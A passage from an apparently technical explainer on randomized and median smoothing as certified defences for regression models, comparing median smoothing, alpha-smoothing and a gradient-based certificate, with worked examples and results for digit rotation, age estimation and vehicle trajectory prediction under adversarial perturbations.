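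When an input arrives, the defender can estimate how likely each possible clean input is. Suppose clean readings of 8, 10 and 12 are equally common, and the defender expects an attacker to lower the reading by about 2, with a standard deviation of 1. If a reading of 8 arrives, there is a 79% chance that the clean reading was 10, and an 11% chance each that it was 8 or 12. The defender then averages the model's predictions for the three readings, weighted by these probabilities.

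If nobody attacked, this correction would make the prediction worse, so the distribution should include the possibility of no attack. The simplest version also has to keep the entire training set available, and iterative attacks such as PGD usually have no formula for p(x′ | x). The defender has to guess the distribution, and an attacker who knows the guess can choose a perturbation that the defender considers unlikely.

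If the distribution is simple Gaussian noise, the framework leads to randomized smoothing. Its certificates cover every perturbation within the budget, not just random noise.

### From a stable label to a bounded interval

A certificate for a classifier guarantees that the label stays the same for every perturbation up to a certain size. A regression model's output nearly always changes when its input is perturbed, so its certificate has to give an interval that contains every possible output. If both ends of the interval differ from the clean prediction by less than the attack's success threshold, no perturbation up to that size can succeed.

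Such an interval would help the detectors in a chemical plant. If the detection threshold is τ and a certificate shows that an attacker can shift the prediction by at most b, any false reading that avoids the alarm must lie within τ + b of the clean prediction.

A certificate limits how far a model's output can move but doesn't limit its prediction error, so a model that always predicts the same value would have a perfect certificate.

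### Median smoothing

Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020) used median smoothing in *Detection as Regression* to certify object detectors, which predict the coordinates of a box around each object. The smoothed model makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, runs the original model on the copies, and outputs the median result. A median is easier to bound than a mean, because a few extreme outputs can move a mean by any amount.

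To derive the bound, choose an output level u and let q be the share of noisy copies with an output of at most u. A perturbation with an L2 size of R moves the centre of the noise by R/σ standard deviations. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the share of outputs at or below u can fall no further than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − R/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The median stays at or below u as long as this share is at least one half, which requires q ≥ Φ(R/σ). The same argument in the other direction gives a lower bound. If Q(q) is the value below which a share q of the clean input's noisy outputs lie, every perturbation δ of size R or less satisfies

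Q(Φ(−R/σ)) ≤ median at x + δ ≤ Q(Φ(R/σ))

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the attacker's budget R is 0.25, so R/σ is 0.5. Since Φ(0.5) is 0.69, the median under attack must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the clean input's noisy outputs. If these outputs are steering angles, normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the certified interval runs from 2 to 4 degrees.

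More noise allows a larger R for the same percentiles, but also makes the model's outputs vary more and can make them less accurate. The defender also has to estimate the percentiles from a finite number of runs. At R = 2σ, the upper limit is the 97.7th percentile, and about 100 runs are enough to be 90% sure that the highest output lies above it. The same confidence requires about 1,700 runs at R = 3σ and about 73,000 at R = 4σ.

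### Averaging the middle outputs

Rekavandi and colleagues (2024) developed α-smoothing, which discards a share α of the highest outputs and the same share of the lowest, then averages the rest. The result is a compromise between the mean and the median. Zhang and Frank describe the certificate as using the probability that the model's output on a noisy copy of the input falls within an acceptable range.

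Trimming makes the final average more reliable than a single output. Suppose that under attack each of 100 outputs has a 60% chance of being acceptable. With α = 0.49, the method averages only the two middle outputs. Both are sure to be acceptable if no more than 49 outputs fall outside the acceptable range, which has a probability of about 97%. With α = 0.35, the method averages the middle 30 outputs. These are all sure to be acceptable if no more than 35 outputs fall outside the range, which has a probability of only about 18%.

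The guarantee centres the acceptable range on the original model's output, although the system uses the smoothed output. Zhang and Frank criticise this as a mismatch. The guarantee still limits how far an attack can move the smoothed output, but the limit is twice as wide. If the smoothed outputs before and after the attack are both within 10 degrees of the same value, they can differ from each other by up to 20 degrees.

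Smoothing also doesn't reliably repair an overfitted network. Hou and colleagues applied α-smoothing to such networks, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Smoothing kept the error low under attack for data with one input, but worked poorly for simulated data with five inputs and medical data with ten.

### Adding the gradient to the certificate

Zhang and Frank's certificate uses the mean of the noisy outputs and centres the interval on the smoothed prediction. The mean has no useful bound unless something is known about the outputs, so they first use their variance C. For any model with this variance, a perturbation of size R can shift the mean by at most

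√C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)

This bound assumes the worst about why the outputs vary. They may vary because the smoothed model slopes steadily in one direction, which helps an attacker, or because the original model goes up and down in ways that mostly cancel out. The length of the smoothed model's gradient, ‖G‖, helps to distinguish these cases and gives the tighter bound

R‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

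The steady slope contributes the term R‖G‖. The rest of the formula covers the variation that the slope doesn't explain, and for small perturbations it grows only with the square of R.

In the steering example, C is 4, σ is 0.5 and R is 0.25. The variance alone limits the shift to 1.07 degrees. If the gradient has a length of 1 degree per unit of input, the limit falls to 0.61 degrees. If its length is 4, the gradient accounts for all the variance and the limit is 1 degree, so knowing the gradient barely lowers the limit.

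Calculating the bound doesn't require the gradient's direction, which would take far too many runs to estimate for an image. Another version also uses the mean and the known limits of the output, such as the possible range of an angle, and solves for the bound numerically.

Zhang and Frank tested this version on 100 images of rotated handwritten digits. The network predicts the angle of rotation, and the certificate had to guarantee that the prediction would stay within 10 degrees of its original value. The average certified perturbation size was 0.210 with the gradient, 0.090 without it and 0.120 for α-smoothing. The next table shows the share of images for which the prediction was within 10 degrees of the true angle and the certificate covered perturbations of the given size.

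| L2 size of the perturbation | With gradient | Without gradient | α-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 81% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 95% | 57% | 65% |
| 0.15 | 95% | 2% | 39% |
| 0.20 | 54% | 1% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 1% | 0% |

The advantage comes partly from the noise level. The gradient certificate worked best with a noise standard deviation of 0.75, while α-smoothing worked best at 0.06 and certified nothing at 0.5 or above.

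Even the best certificates cover only faint changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 0.21 spread evenly over the 784 pixels changes each pixel by about 2 of 255 brightness steps.

The gradient certificate also did better on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of six years. Its average certified size was 2.15, compared with 0.82 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing for 59 of the 100 images. These averages don't show how accurate the age estimates remained under such heavy noise.

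To test how conservative the certificates are, Zhang and Frank used PGD to look for perturbations that moved the predicted angle by more than 10 degrees. PGD found none within its search limit for 18 of the 100 digit images. For the other 82, it found perturbations averaging 3.4 times the certified size. The true limit for those 82 images could lie anywhere between the certified size and the size PGD found, because PGD may miss the smallest successful perturbation.

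For two of the 82 images, however, PGD succeeded within the certified size, in one case at only 39% of it. Zhang and Frank attribute this to errors in estimating the variance and gradient from a finite number of runs. Their confidence intervals use an approximation that becomes exact only as the number of runs grows. A certificate calculated from a sample can therefore be wrong even though the mathematical bound is exact.

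### Smoothing predictions of other cars' paths

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested smoothing without calculating certificates. Their models use another vehicle's recent movements to predict where it will go. The attacker is that vehicle's driver, who slightly changes the steering and acceleration so that the model predicts the wrong path. The attack is a white-box version of PGD, limited to movements that a real car could make.

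The attacks target two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, in two situations. In recordings from German roundabouts, the attacker tries to enter in front of another car. In data from a driving simulator, the attacker turns left across the path of an oncoming car. The smoothed models average their predictions over 20 copies of the attacker's past path, with noise added either to the recorded positions or to the steering and acceleration that produced them.

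The table shows the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths, for noise of 0.25 metres and two limits on the attack. These are mostly the settings that worked best for each model.

| Situation and model | Smoothing | No attack | Attack, 0.25 m | Attack, 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, Trajectron++ | None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| Roundabout, Trajectron++ | Positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
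| Roundabout, Trajectron++ | Controls, also during training | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| Roundabout, ADAPT | None | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Roundabout, ADAPT | Controls | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Left turn, Trajectron++ | None | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| Left turn, Trajectron++ | Positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| Left turn, ADAPT | None | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| Left turn, ADAPT | Controls | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |

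Smoothing helped Trajectron++ enormously against attacks on the roundabouts but hardly at all on left turns. Without an attack, it roughly tripled the model's error on the roundabouts. Schumann and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal at most, which is true only of the other three combinations in the table. The increase on the roundabouts is only 20 to 30 centimetres, which may be worth accepting if attacks are a serious concern, but it also affects ordinary driving, which is far more common than attacks.

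Some kinds of noise can also make an attack more damaging. Adding one metre of control noise to Trajectron++, without retraining the model, raised its error under the weakest roundabout attack from 5.0 to 10.6 metres.

Schumann and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed the attacks for the smoothed models. If they reused perturbations computed on the original models, the results would overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the smoothing. A certificate would avoid this uncertainty. They suggest testing whether α-smoothing can give bounds on predicted paths that are narrow enough to be useful.

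### Model runs and realistic budgets

Smoothing multiplies the computing time by the number of noisy copies. Twenty copies may be manageable, but Zhang and Frank used 5,000 runs per image for the age estimates. A steering system that receives 20 images a second would have 10 microseconds per run if it did the runs one after another. Parallel processing helps, but a car's computer has limited capacity. The simulated chemical plant would be much easier to protect this way, since its detectors are small networks and new readings arrive only every 36 seconds.

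A car maker could calculate certificates in advance for a set of test images, but the certificates wouldn't cover new images the car encounters on the road. The smoothed model would still have to run on several copies of each new image to make its prediction.

These certificates also limit the perturbation by its L2 size, which suits faint noise spread over an image but not a visible patch on the road. An attacker who changes 5% of the pixels in a digit image by 0.3 each creates a perturbation with an L2 size of about 1.9, nine times the average size that the gradient certificate covers. A larger patch on a larger image would exceed the certified size by even more. A road patch also appears in many successive images, while each certificate covers only one prediction.

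A compromised sensor poses a similar problem, because the attacker can change one reading a lot and leave the others alone. To cover a change of ten standard deviations, the defender would have to add noise of several standard deviations to every reading, which would hide most of the information.

Taking the median of separate models' predictions would protect better against this kind of attacker. Suppose nine models predict the same quantity, each from a separate group of sensors. An attacker who controls two sensors can corrupt at most two predictions, so the median stays between the third-lowest and third-highest of the clean predictions, however false the two readings are. However, each model has fewer sensors to work with and is probably less accurate. The protection also disappears if the attacker controls a sensor in five of the groups, since five false predictions can move the median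 anywhere.
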